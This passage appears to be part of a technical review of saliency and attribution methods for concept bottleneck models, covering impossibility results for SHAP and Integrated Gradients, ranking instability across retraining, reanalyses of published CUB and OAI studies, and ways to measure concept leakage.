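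SHAP and IG did about as well as random guessing in almost all the experiments. The results were similar when Bilodeau and colleagues set the size of the variation anywhere from 1% to 50% of the feature's range. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs around an example, did much better than guessing on some of the tabular datasets. On the images, every method did about as well as guessing.

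The tabular datasets are the better guide to a label predictor, because most of them have about ten inputs and Bilodeau and colleagues used small ReLU networks for them. These results suggest that the problem occurs in such trained models and that local methods sometimes partly fix it. However, the researchers left out categorical features, so the tests provide no direct evidence about yes-or-no concepts.

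Attribution scores can often be wrong even for a very simple class of models. Bilodeau and colleagues consider one-input functions such as ax² − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. This class is too limited for the theorem to apply. Yet for a baseline distribution with mean zero and mean square between ½ and 1, a complete and linear score has the opposite sign from the slope for at least 28% of the functions.

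### Which label predictors the theorem covers

The theorem does not apply to a linear label predictor, such as the one Koh and colleagues used for CUB. The class of linear functions contains A but not B, C or D, and a score measured from a known baseline determines the weight of any concept whose value differs from that baseline. The theorem does generally apply to the small neural network they used for the knee X-rays in OAI, because its inputs are continuous readings and each of the functions B, C and D needs only one ReLU.

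The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem does not apply to it. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for small enough changes in an input, a rule based on the gradient can distinguish sensitive models from insensitive ones without error, while IG and SHAP are still not guaranteed to do better than guessing. But people who ask about a concept usually want to know what would happen if it were absent, which is a large change. At c = 0.9, the gradient of B is −1, which suggests that setting c to 0 would raise the output by 0.9, but doing so would actually lower it by 0.9.

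Whether the assumption of continuous inputs holds depends on what the label predictor takes as input. Concept logits can be any real number, so they satisfy the assumption as long as the example is not too close to the baseline. Probabilities are also continuous, but the formal statement requires the baseline to be inside their range, and a baseline of exactly 0 is at the edge. This makes little difference, since the four functions above use that baseline and show the same failure.

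Bilodeau and colleagues say that their proof extends to discrete inputs that take more than a few values, so it does not cover strictly binary concepts. Any function of a single 0-or-1 input is a straight line through two points, which rules out the bends in B, C and D. If the label predictor adds up separate effects of binary concepts, the score of a present concept, measured from a baseline of absence, is exactly how much the output would fall if the concept were absent.

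The problem returns when binary concepts interact. When a and b are 0 or 1, the functions min(1, a + b) and max(0, a + b − 1) from the last section become "a or b" and "a and b". With both concepts present, the two functions still have identical IG and single-baseline SHAP maps when computed from zero. A rule that uses only these maps can therefore do no better than guess which function's output drops to 0 when we remove a, and this is the kind of question people ask about on-or-off concepts.

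Another weakness of IG is that it can give different scores to functions that agree on every binary input. For example, a · b and a² · b have the same output for all four combinations of 0 and 1, but at (1, 1), IG from a zero baseline gives (½, ½) for the first and (⅔, ⅓) for the second. The scores differ because IG's path runs through fractional values, which a binary label predictor never receives. Single-baseline SHAP evaluates only the on-or-off combinations, so it gives (½, ½) for both.

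### Querying the label predictor instead

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then answering it by running the model on changed inputs. In their example, the model has ten features and its output cannot change faster than its inputs. The question is whether changing the features by up to 5% can change the output by more than 1%. They estimate that about 20,000 random queries would detect a sensitive model over 90% of the time and would never flag an insensitive one. More queries would be needed if the output changed only at the very edge of the tested range. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together.

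Concept bottleneck models are well suited to this approach. We can change the concept values and rerun only the label predictor, which is usually far smaller than the encoder. If each of k concepts is either on or off, we can count the evaluations exactly, leaving aside the one for the original prediction:

| What we change | Evaluations | k = 10 | k = 112 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each concept alone | k | 10 | 112 |
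| Each pair of concepts | k(k − 1)/2 | 45 | 6,216 |
| Every combination | 2ᵏ | 1,024 | about 5.2 × 10³³ |

With ten binary concepts, we can compute the label predictor's output for all 1,024 combinations and so answer every on-or-off question about it. This can take less computation than an attribution map. For the tables in their experiments, Bilodeau and colleagues estimated SHAP with 500 subsets of features and 100 background examples, which can take up to 50,000 evaluations for each example explained. The ten OAI readings are graded, so a full search takes more computation, but trying five values of each would need only about 9.8 million evaluations.

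An exhaustive search over combinations of CUB's 112 concepts would take more than 10¹⁷ years at a billion evaluations per second. For a linear label predictor, 112 single changes are enough, because the effects of several changes on a logit add up. For a flexible label predictor, single changes can miss dependencies. They miss the predictor "a or b", for example, in which removing either concept alone does nothing. Testing all 6,216 pairs would reveal it, but not a predictor in which any one of three concepts is enough.

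### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

The results so far concern one fixed model. Correlated concepts create another difficulty, because two training runs can produce equally accurate models that rank the concepts differently. In *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads show that no ranking of features can have all of three properties when features are collinear, meaning so strongly correlated that they carry nearly the same information:

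- It is *faithful* if it puts feature j above feature k whenever the model's attribution score for j is higher. This is narrower than the meaning of "faithful" elsewhere, because the scores themselves might be misleading.
- It is *stable* if it is the same for every retrained model.
- It is *complete* if it ranks every pair, with no ties. This has nothing to do with scores adding up to the output.

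To prove this, suppose that one training run gives j a higher score than k and another gives k a higher score than j. A complete ranking must place one above the other, say j above k. A stable ranking must keep that order for both models. But a ranking faithful to the second model must place k above j, which is a contradiction.

The argument requires that such a pair of models exists, which Caraker and colleagues derive from symmetry. If two features play interchangeable roles in the data and the training procedure treats them identically, each is equally likely to get the higher score. The computer program Lean has checked the core proof.

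Their experiments show that correlation alone is not enough to make feature rankings unstable. They trained 50 tree-based models on a breast cancer dataset with 30 features. Two measurements with a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance changed order in 48% of comparisons, but another pair with a correlation of 0.82 and clearly different importance did so in only 2%. Neural networks were less stable overall. Across 20 of them, 87% of the 435 feature pairs changed order more than 10% of the time. Random sampling in the SHAP calculation explains little of this, since repeating the calculation on a single network produced that much instability in only 11% of pairs.

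Concept bottleneck models often use concepts that cause this problem. *Graph Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that concepts tend to occur together in nature, as "fur" and "whiskers" do, and that existing models overlook these correlations. Two features of how people build concept datasets strengthen these correlations.

Class-level labels use a majority vote to give every photograph of a species the same labels, which removes much of the variation that could separate two concepts. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, found that CUB's class-level labels agree with the labels for individual photographs only about 82% of the time. Suppose that "yellow belly" and "yellow breast" belong to the same half of the species, and that each photograph's labels differ from its species' labels 18% of the time, independently for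 each concept. The correlation between the two concepts across photographs is then about 0.41 before the vote and exactly 1 after it.

A linear label predictor trained on those labels cannot distinguish the two concepts. Every training step changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays at its random starting value, and the random seed determines which concept ranks higher. Adding a penalty on large weights would gradually shrink the difference towards zero. A label predictor trained on predicted concepts receives values that are not quite identical, but Saralajew and colleagues point out that predicting all concepts from one shared representation can also make them correlated.

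*One-hot* concepts are the other source of correlation. These are groups in which exactly one concept is present, such as bill shapes, so we can work out any one of them from the rest. Suppose a label predictor has weights of 2, 1 and 0 for cone-shaped, dagger-shaped and hooked bills. We can subtract 2 from each weight and add 2 to the bias without changing any prediction, because every bird has exactly one bill shape. The weights become 0, −1 and −2, so "hooked" now has the largest absolute gradient instead of "cone-shaped". The total score for the group is more dependable, because it is the same for both versions if we measure it relative to the average bird.

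Caraker and colleagues respond by giving up completeness. They train many models, average each feature's scores across them, and report a tie when the difference is too small to distinguish from the variation between models. The two measurements with a correlation of 0.98 still changed order 30% of the time when scores were averaged over 25 models. Reducing that rate to 5% would take about 120 models, according to their formula.

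Whether averaging over training runs is the right remedy depends on the question. An ornithologist who wants to know which markings identify a goldfinch should not rely on an order that depends on the random seed, so a tie between "yellow belly" and "yellow breast" is the better answer. An auditor of one deployed model needs to know what that model does. If its weights for the two concepts are 2 and 0, its own map is correct, even if the next training run would reverse them. Averaging the two runs would give each concept a weight of 1, wrongly suggesting that correcting "yellow breast" would change the deployed model's prediction.

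Agreement between training runs is not evidence of correctness either. If a hundred runs all learned "a or b", their IG maps would agree, but when both concepts are present, each map would also match the one for "a and b".

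## Saliency maps made of trained concept bottleneck models

Margeloiu and colleagues were the first to draw saliency maps of a trained concept bottleneck model's label predictor. To judge whether a model depends on its concepts in the right way, they compared it with a reference model that they call a *concept oracle*.

The concept oracle is the label predictor from independent training, given the true concepts of each test photograph instead of the encoder's predictions. Because it is both trained and tested on true concepts, it has no information about the bird beyond the concept labels. Margeloiu and colleagues reasoned that a model that uses its concepts as intended should depend on them as the oracle does. They computed Integrated Gradients (IG) maps for the oracle, a sequential model and a joint model on the CUB bird dataset. They measured agreement with R², the share of the variation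 in one set of scores explained by a straight-line fit to the other set.

| Label predictors compared | R² between their IG maps |
|---|---|
| Oracle and sequential | 0.47 ± 0.04 |
| Oracle and joint | 0.24 ± 0.07 |
| Sequential and joint | 0.07 ± 0.04 |

They concluded that the models use the predicted concepts as proxies for the label. For example, the predicted value for "black wing" partly encodes the species, and the label predictor uses that information.

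This may well be true of the joint model. Joint training lets the label loss shape the concept values, and Margeloiu and colleagues gave the concept loss a weight of only 0.01 on CUB. They say the results depend heavily on this choice. They also have more direct evidence from models with a single concept. The explanation fits the sequential model less well. Its encoder is the same as the independent model's and is trained only on concepts, so, as they point out, its training doesn't reward learning the label. Yet its maps share less than half their variation with the oracle's. The predicted values might carry some information about the species by accident, but a low R² can also have more ordinary causes.

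### How two honest models can disagree

One cause is the form of the inputs. The oracle takes zeros and ones. Margeloiu and colleagues follow the training methods of Koh and colleagues, whose sequential and joint label predictors take logits, but they do not report which form their own models used or the baseline for these maps. If the baseline was zero, the oracle's map gives every absent concept a score of zero, while a map over logits gives it a large score because its logit is far below zero.

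For example, the goldfinch predictor from earlier has weights of 2 for "yellow belly", 1 for "black wing" and −3 for "hooked bill". A goldfinch has the true concepts (1, 1, 0), so the oracle's map is (2, 1, 0). A second predictor with the same weights might receive logits of 3, 3 and −3, which are correct for all three concepts. Its map would be (6, 3, 9). The R² between the two maps is only 0.25, and it doesn't show that their correlation is negative.

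The other cause is the weights. Correlated concepts leave a lot of freedom in how a predictor weights them, and with class-level concepts we can construct an extreme case. Choose any positive number dᵢ for each concept, and score species k by

zₖ = −Σ dᵢ |cᵢ − cₖᵢ|,

where cᵢ is the bird's value for concept i and cₖᵢ is the species' label for it. When concepts are 0 or 1, |cᵢ − cₖᵢ| equals cₖᵢ + (1 − 2cₖᵢ)cᵢ, so this is a linear label predictor. The score is zero if the bird matches the species on every concept and negative otherwise. The predictor therefore names every species correctly from its true concepts, whatever the dᵢ are, as long as no two species have identical labels. Its IG map from zero gives dᵢ to each concept the bird has and zero to the rest. We can put the bird's concepts in any order of importance without losing accuracy.

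Suppose we build two such predictors, drawing each dᵢ at random between 0 and 1, and compute their saliency maps for a bird that has 24 of the 112 concepts. The R² between the maps is about 0.49, and all of that agreement comes from both maps being zero for the same absent concepts. This is close to the 0.47 for the sequential model, although neither predictor has any hidden information about the species. An R² of this size is therefore weak evidence for proxies, though 0.49 is not an estimate of what the study should have found, because trained predictors do not have random weights.

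Margeloiu and colleagues don't report two comparisons that would have helped to separate the causes. Mapping the independent label predictor on both true and predicted concepts would show the effect of the inputs alone, and mapping two oracles trained from different random seeds would show the effect of retraining alone. If the maps of two oracles agreed at only 0.5, then 0.47 would be unremarkable. The drop from 0.47 to 0.24 fits the paper's account of joint training, but the label loss can also stretch some concept values more than others, which changes an IG map even if the values carry no extra information.

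### Four models and a Baltimore oriole

Margeloiu and colleagues reported how closely their label maps agreed but did not publish the maps. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2023) drew such maps with Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation*. They trained four models on CUB with the usual class-level concepts. Each model had a VGG-16, a standard image-recognition network, as its encoder and a single linear layer as its label predictor. For the label predictor they used LRP-0, which should amount to weight times value on a linear layer.

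The models differed in how they were trained and in whether a *sigmoid*, the function that turns a logit into a probability, was applied between the two parts. All four correctly identified a photograph of a Baltimore oriole, but their maps fell into two groups.

| Model | Label predictor reads | Species accuracy | Concept accuracy | Relevance of present concepts | Relevance of absent concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
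| Independent | probabilities | 77.51% | 96.85% | positive | about zero |
| Joint with sigmoid | probabilities | 75.35% | 94.87% | positive | about zero |
| Sequential | logits | 75.35% | 96.85% | negative or zero | positive or zero |
| Joint without sigmoid | logits | 78.75% | 96.12% | negative or zero | positive or zero |

"Present" and "absent" here refer to the encoder's predictions. Furby and colleagues took the first two maps to mean that those models predict the species using only the concepts they predict as present, much as a person would. They took the last two to mean that those models prioritize the absence of concepts. The reversal did not occur for every test photograph, but it was frequent enough for them to consider it noteworthy. They left its cause as an open question.

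They also calculated each concept's percentage contribution, so that users could see which concepts to check and perhaps correct. For the oriole, they report that 38 concepts contributed to the independent model's prediction. No single marking decides the label, as the top three concepts together contributed only about 17%. These were white upperparts (6.04%), yellow as the primary colour (5.83%) and a multi-coloured tail (5.39%).

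Which concepts rank highest is less certain than this even spread. The appendix's full list for the same model and photograph also has 38 contributing concepts, but its top three are yellow underparts (6.93%), a striped wing (6.62%) and a multi-coloured tail (6.27%). It lists white upperparts and a yellow primary colour as absent, with contributions of 0%. Another 14 absent concepts do contribute, including "duck-like shape" at 0.84%, although their relevance rounds to zero.

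Absent concepts can appear in the list because the appendix makes a concept's percentage contribution proportional to its relevance divided by its value, which on a linear layer leaves only the weight. Contribution and relevance can therefore rank concepts quite differently. When the independent model mistook a herring gull for a California gull, the concept with the largest contribution, 6.3%, was a black upper tail, which the encoder gave a probability of only 0.24. The concept with the largest relevance was a white forehead, with a probability of 0.95 and a contribution of 4.9%. A user would be wrong to read the 6.3% as marking the leading reason for this prediction, because it depends on how strongly the species score would respond to a black tail, whether or not the bird seems to have one.

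### Why the signs reversed

The reversal probably occurs because the sequential model and the joint model without a sigmoid use logits as concept values. The appendix to Furby and colleagues' paper confirms that these values were not converted to probabilities. An absent concept therefore has a negative value, and multiplying it by a negative weight gives a positive product. This makes sense, since the lack of a hooked bill is evidence for a goldfinch.

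But this explains only half of the pattern. A present concept has a positive logit, so the product of its logit and weight can be negative only if the weight is negative. Nearly every marking the encoder detected on the oriole would then have to count as evidence against an oriole, even though the model correctly predicted one.

For a closer check, the next table shows three concepts from the sequential model's map of the herring gull, which the model misclassified as a red-legged kittiwake. The logits and ratios are calculated from the published probabilities and relevances.

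| Concept | Probability | Logit | Relevance | Relevance ÷ logit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-purpose bill | 0.193 | −1.43 | +0.085 | −0.060 | 6.0% |
| White upper tail | 0.874 | +1.93 | −0.097 | −0.050 | 5.1% |
| Plain head | 0.389 | −0.45 | +0.014 | −0.032 | 3.2% |

If relevance were weight times value, the fifth column would contain the weights, and all of them would be negative, whether the concept is present or absent. Weight times value also doesn't explain why about half of the 112 concepts have a relevance of zero, including some that are clearly present, such as the oriole's white wing. Nor does it explain why the relevances for the oriole add up to about 1 instead of the logit of the species.

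The software would produce all of this if it used a slightly different calculation, keeping only the positive weights, multiplying each by its concept's value, and dividing the products by their total. With probabilities as inputs, no product can be negative, so no relevance can be either. With logits, an absent concept with a positive weight gives a negative product. If the negative products outweigh the positive ones, the total is negative, and dividing by it reverses every sign in the map.

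To try this on the goldfinch predictor, suppose the encoder finds the yellow belly (logit 2), misses the black wing (−5) and correctly rules out a hooked bill (−4). Weight times value gives 4, −5 and 12, so the goldfinch logit is 11, mostly because the hooked bill is absent. Without the negative weight on the bill, only 4 and −5 remain, which total −1. Dividing each score by that total gives a map of (−4, 5, 0). The yellow belly now looks like strong evidence against a goldfinch, the missed black wing looks like evidence for one, and the bill, the main reason for the prediction, has a score of zero.

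Other published maps fit the same account. For one photograph, the joint model without a sigmoid gave "medium size" a relevance of −5.7, as we would expect if the positive and negative products nearly cancelled, leaving a total close to zero. For a hooded merganser, the same model's map has the usual signs, with present concepts positive, as it should if the total was positive. These maps don't prove what the software did, but we can explain them without assuming that two of the models learned to rely on the absence of concepts. Anyone with the models could settle the question by printing the linear layer's weights.

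There is a similar reason to doubt the more reassuring finding that the independent model and the joint model with a sigmoid use only present concepts. Multiplying weight by value gives a score near zero to any concept with a probability near zero, so these label predictors could depend heavily on the absence of a hooked bill and still produce the same maps. If the software also discarded negative weights, the maps could not have shown evidence against the species, even from concepts that were present.

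The contribution figures avoid some of these difficulties because they follow the weights. For the oriole, the same five concepts rank highest in the independent model and the joint model with a sigmoid: yellow underparts, a yellow belly, a striped wing, a multi-coloured tail and a grey bill. All five are also among the sequential model's top six, and three are among the top five of the joint model without a sigmoid. This comparison covers only one species out of 200 and only the weights that the maps kept. Still, the label predictors seem to resemble one another more than their maps do, which is another reason to be careful with the low R² values that Margeloiu and colleagues report.

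### From concepts to pixels

Both studies also made saliency maps of the encoder, and their findings agree. Margeloiu and colleagues found that "wing pattern" responded to the whole bird in both the joint and the independent model, and that plain gradients, SmoothGrad and IG all failed to single out the leg for "leg colour". Mistaken predictions were not the cause, because they chose photographs for which both models had predicted the concept correctly. They suspected that existing saliency methods might be poorly suited to concept bottleneck models.

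Furby and colleagues likewise found relevance spread over most of the bird, often with a peak at the eye. They measured the distance from each map's strongest point to the marked position of the body part the concept describes. In images 299 pixels wide, the average distance was around 100 pixels with LRP and about a third greater with IG. In one map the concept "dagger-shaped bill" did seem to respond to the bill, but the model used the same region for other concepts too, so that map alone would give too good an impression of the encoder.

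The class-level labels are a likely cause, since an encoder can learn them from any feature that identifies the species. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, tested this idea with artificial images of three playing cards. The concepts are the individual cards, and the class is the rank of the hand in three-card poker. In two versions of the dataset, each image is labelled with the cards it shows (*instance-level* concepts), and the cards occur in many combinations. In a third version, every hand of a given rank contains the same three cards.

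With instance-level concepts, the encoder relied on the right part of the image. For most cards, 70–80% of the positive relevance fell on the correct card, compared with only about 10–30% of the negative relevance. With class-level concepts, most maps did not highlight the correct card. The two and the four of hearts, for example, appear only in the straight flush and always together, so the encoder cannot learn from the training data which concept belongs to which card. The four of clubs appears in two different hands, and its map was one of the few that were correct.

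Concept accuracy did not reveal this, as it was slightly higher for the class-level models (99.99%) than for the instance-level ones (99.93% and 99.91%). In *Interpreting Concept Models For Effective Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby (2025) concludes that, given suitable training data, these models can tie concepts to meaningful parts of an image, but that correlated concepts make them more sensitive to unrelated parts.

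*SL-CBM* changes the model instead of the data. A small convolutional layer produces a map of the image for each concept, and the model combines these maps with an overall comparison of the image to each concept to get the concept values. The maps are therefore used to predict the label, whereas the other studies computed theirs after the prediction. The map for a class is the sum of the concept maps, each multiplied by that concept's weight in the label predictor.

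The improvement in location is uneven. RIVAL-10 is a set of about 26,000 photographs with outlines of the labelled attributes. The test on this set divides the overlap between a concept map and the true outline by the total area the two cover. *SL-CBM* scored 16.2% on this measure, slightly below the 17.1% of an earlier model, CSS. It did better when the overlap was divided by the map's own area, scoring 44.6% against CSS's 39.3%, so a larger share of what it highlighted was correct. Overlap for the class maps was below 0.2% for every model in the comparison.

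The class map uses the label predictor's weights, but summing the concept maps loses most of their information about the concepts. If "yellow belly" and "striped belly" have weights of 1 and −1 and equally strong maps over the same region, the maps cancel, and the belly looks irrelevant to a label that depends on both concepts. The weights are a better guide to how the label predictor uses each concept.

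Even perfect pixel maps would not show which concepts drive the model's predictions. The encoder could locate every playing card correctly while the label predictor makes no use of half of them, or uses small variations in the concept values to predict the hand.

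## Extra information in the concept values

When concept values leak extra information, a saliency map can describe the label predictor perfectly and still mislead the reader about why it made its prediction. For example, a person reads both 0.91 and 0.97 as "present", but a label predictor can use the difference to distinguish two species.

Suppose a model has to tell goldfinches from crows. Both species have black wings, and the encoder gives "black wing" a value of 0.97 for goldfinches and 0.91 for crows. It gives "yellow belly" a value of 1 for goldfinches and 0 for crows. The label predictor computes the goldfinch logit minus the crow logit as

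100 × "black wing" + 2 × "yellow belly" − 95,

which is 4 for a goldfinch and −4 for a crow. All the concept predictions are correct once we round them, and so are the labels.

If we compute Integrated Gradients (IG) for a goldfinch with the crow's values as the baseline, "black wing" gets 6 and "yellow belly" gets 2. These scores are exact, because three quarters of the difference between the model's outputs for the two birds comes through the "black wing" input. But a reader would conclude that the model separates the species mainly by wing colour, even though both have black wings.

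A birder would notice this mistake, so comparing a map with the true concepts can expose some leakage. Leakage is harder to notice in a concept that should matter. If "yellow belly" were 0.97 for goldfinches, 0.91 for yellow warblers and 0 for crows, a map of goldfinch against crow would rightly rank "yellow belly" first, but it would not show that the same value also separates goldfinches from yellow warblers.

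In principle, one concept value can carry the entire label, even when the label predictor is linear. Give each species k its own code tₖ, between 0.9 and 1 if it has black wings and between 0 and 0.1 if it doesn't, and let the encoder output the code of the species it recognises. Then use the logits

zₖ = S(2tₖŵ − tₖ²),

where ŵ is the value for "black wing" and S is a large constant. Each zₖ equals −S(ŵ − tₖ)² plus a term Sŵ² that all species share, and a shared term does not affect the prediction. The model therefore picks the species whose code is closest to ŵ. With 200 codes in such narrow ranges the weights would have to be enormous, but a model that uses logits as concept values can space the codes further apart.

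### Grading a knee from one concept

Margeloiu and colleagues showed that trained models do something similar. For each of the ten clinical readings, they trained models on the OAI knee X-rays with that reading as the only concept. They compared these models with the concept oracle, which predicts the arthritis grade from the true reading. A model that used its concept as intended should not have done much better than the oracle.

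| Model | Error in grade, one concept | Error in grade, all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Concept oracle | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

The errors are root mean squares, averaged over five training runs, and the ranges cover the ten readings. Every joint model did far better than the oracle. The best joint model used the tenth reading, one of the two least informative. Its error was 0.44, compared with 0.80 for the oracle using the same reading. That is as low as the error of the ordinary network without concepts that Koh and colleagues trained.

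A saliency map could not have revealed this, because when there is only one concept, any complete method assigns the whole change in output to it, regardless of what information its value contains.

Leakage is especially useful to the model in this experiment because one reading cannot determine the grade. All ten true readings nearly can (the oracle's error was 0.16), so a joint model with ten concepts may gain less from leakage. But some leakage seems to occur even when training does not reward it. For the sixth reading, the independent model had a lower error than the oracle (0.65 versus 0.70), although both use the same label predictor. The predicted reading was therefore more useful than the true one, probably because a continuous prediction contains hints about the rest of the knee.

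*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) reports similar conclusions from two other early papers. Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) found leakage in soft concept values such as probabilities, and weaker leakage even in values of exactly 0 or 1. They and Havasi and colleagues (2022) both found that leakage occurs when the input contains more information about the label than the concepts do.

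### Measuring leakage

Makonnen and colleagues define leakage as the information about the label y that the predicted concepts ĉ contain beyond the true concepts c:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c).

Here H(y | c) is the uncertainty about the label that remains when we know the true concepts, and H(y | ĉ, c) is the uncertainty that remains when we also know the predicted values. To estimate the two, the researchers trained one classifier on the true concepts and another on both sets of values, then compared how well they predicted the label. They tested this method on artificial data with controlled amounts of leakage. The estimated leakage nearly always fell when the actual leakage did, and the estimates were steadiest with XGBoost, a method based on decision trees. A few estimates were negative, although true leakage cannot be.

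Suppose "black wing" were the only concept in our example and the two species were equally common. The true concept would leave one bit of uncertainty about the species and the predicted value would remove it, so the leakage would be one bit. If we add "yellow belly", the true concepts identify the species, so H(y | c) and the measured leakage are both zero. But the label predictor still gets three quarters of its answer from the leaked difference in "black wing".

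The same problem arises with CUB's class-level concepts. If no two species have the same 112 labels, the true concepts determine the species and this measure is always zero. That limits the measure's use, because CUB is the most common dataset in the field. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) counted CUB in 72 of 123 papers.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, look at one concept at a time instead. Their *concepts-task leakage* score asks whether the predicted value says more about the label than the true concept does. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* gives it as

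CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y)),

where I(ĉᵢ; y) is the information that the value of concept i gives about the label. In our example "black wing" scores 1, the maximum, with or without "yellow belly". On CUB, suppose that half of 200 equally common species have black wings. The true concept then gives one bit of information about the species, out of about 7.6. A value that encoded the whole species would score 0.87. A companion score, *interconcept leakage*, applies the same idea to pairs of concepts.

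Parisini and colleagues illustrate leakage with two binary concepts and the label "concept 1 or concept 2". When they trained the encoder without the label, its values for concept 1 clustered near 0 and 1, apart from a group of uncertain cases near 0.5. With joint training and a weak concept loss, the values for concept 1 followed the label more closely than they followed the concept.

The CTL score can also miss leaks. If an encoder makes mistakes about a concept, the concept's value loses some legitimate information about the label, and this loss can cancel out a leak in the score. Leaked information can also be spread over several concepts. Suppose one value equals the brightness of the photograph and another equals the brightness plus a small species code. Neither value alone gives much information about the species, but a linear label predictor can subtract one from the other and recover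 the code.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) takes a third approach, withholding some known properties of the images from training and testing whether the concept values reveal them anyway. The *uncertainty reduction ratio* is the share of a withheld property's uncertainty that the concept values remove, beyond what the true concepts already remove. The researchers also built a model with a strict bottleneck by adding a loss that penalises anything in a concept's value that cannot be predicted from the true concept.

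| Dataset | Ratio, ordinary network | Ratio, concept bottleneck | Accuracy, concept bottleneck | Accuracy, strictest bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 35.0% | 28.1% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 45.5% | 18.1% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.8% | 18.5% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB | 3.8% | 3.8% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.5% | 1.4% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

The clearest example is Shapes3D, a dataset of images that show a simple object in a room, where the label is the object's shape. The concepts cover only the object's colour and size, but the concept bottleneck model still recognised every shape. A saliency map of its label predictor would attribute a prediction of "sphere" to colour and size, and give a precise share to each. When the researchers restricted the concept values to information about the concepts, accuracy fell to 30.1%.

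The low ratio for CUB is less reassuring than it looks, because an ordinary network trained without concepts also scores 3.8%. Probably the remaining concepts nearly identify the species, and the species largely determines the withheld attributes, which leaves little extra information for any model to add.

Leakage in the concept values also does not prove that the label predictor uses the leaked information. On Shapes3D, the concept values removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about the scene's orientation, which is unrelated to the object's shape.

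### Wrong concepts without leakage

Suppose an encoder swaps two concepts, so that the output called "yellow belly" is 1 exactly when the wing is black, and the output called "black wing" is 1 exactly when the belly is yellow. Together, the two values contain no information beyond the true concepts, so there is no leakage by the measure of Makonnen and colleagues. A label predictor trained on these values would be as accurate as before, but every saliency map would attribute the prediction to the wrong marking. Schmalwasser and colleagues note that leakage and wrong concepts can each occur without the other.

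They tested this with post-hoc models. Each image showed one object with a shape, a colour and a texture, which together define 36 classes. They compared two label predictors that took the same concept values as input. One learned from those values, and the other applied the correct rule for turning true concepts into classes.

| Source of the concept labels | Concepts correct | Accuracy, learned predictor | Accuracy, correct rule |
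|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of image | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| True labels, very different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| CLIP (image–text model) | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 (image model) | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO (object detector) | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The learned predictor was nearly perfect in every row, so its accuracy does not show whether the concept values represent the concepts they are named after. Concept accuracy is also unreliable for this. With labels from Grounding DINO, 85% of the concepts were correct, but the correct rule did little better than guessing. The detector often failed to recognise concepts that were present, and an encoder that nearly always predicts "absent" is right about most concepts in most images.

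Random labelling errors did little harm because they average out during training, but consistent errors do not. If an image–text model labels a boat in every image with water, the encoder learns to detect water, and a saliency map of the label predictor would then show "boat" as a reason for the prediction.

Many recent post-hoc models have a further weakness, which Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, call the *linearity problem*. These models compute the concepts as a linear function of the network's internal features, h(x), and the label as a linear function of the concepts. The label logits are then

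W_f W_c h(x) = W h(x),

where W_c and W_f are the weights of the two steps. The product is a single linear classifier on the internal features. With enough concepts, it can be the same classifier whichever concepts we choose.

The saliency map depends on which quantities we use as concepts. Suppose a logit is 2a + b for the concepts a and b. If we replace them with the meaningless quantities u = a + b and v = a − b, the same logit is 1.5u + 0.5v. Every prediction stays the same, but the map now ranks u first instead of a.

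Tapli and colleagues found that linear models reached over 85% accuracy on 100 classes of everyday images even when the concepts were random strings of letters or terms from Roman law. This fits Schmalwasser and colleagues' proof that a label predictor can undo random mixing. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) states a similar result for any features that separate the classes linearly.

As a remedy, Tapli and colleagues propose a non-linear step inside the encoder. With it, replacing relevant concepts with random strings lowered accuracy from about 85% to about 60%, so the model still classified most images correctly using nonsense. They also propose testing the concept set before training by measuring whether each image activates a few concepts strongly or all of them about equally. The score is lower for more selective concepts and cannot exceed about 4.61. The everyday images scored 3.66 with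 relevant concepts and 4.50 with concepts from Roman law. On CUB, the scores were 4.31 with bird attributes and 4.49 with Roman law, so the test can barely distinguish the two concept sets there.

### Side paths and concept embeddings

Other models carry the extra information in a side path. In a *hybrid* concept bottleneck model, this is a set of unnamed activations that the label predictor reads alongside the named concepts. Suppose that

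logit = 0.5 × "yellow belly" + 0.1 × "black wing" + 5z,

where z is an unnamed activation. For a bird with both markings and z = 0.9, the logit is 5.1. A map restricted to the named concepts gives 0.5 and 0.1, which correctly ranks the belly above the wing but omits 88% of the logit.

We can use completeness as a simple check. If the named concepts account for only 0.6 of a change of 5.1, the rest comes from elsewhere, and including z in the map shows where. The map still doesn't show what z means, and we have to choose a baseline for z because an unnamed activation has no natural value for "absent". One option is its average over the training data.

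Side paths are harder to separate in *concept embedding models*, where each concept is a vector. As Parisini and colleagues describe them, the encoder produces two vectors for each concept, c⁺ for "present" and c⁻ for "absent", along with a probability p. The label predictor receives the mixture

p · c⁺ + (1 − p) · c⁻.

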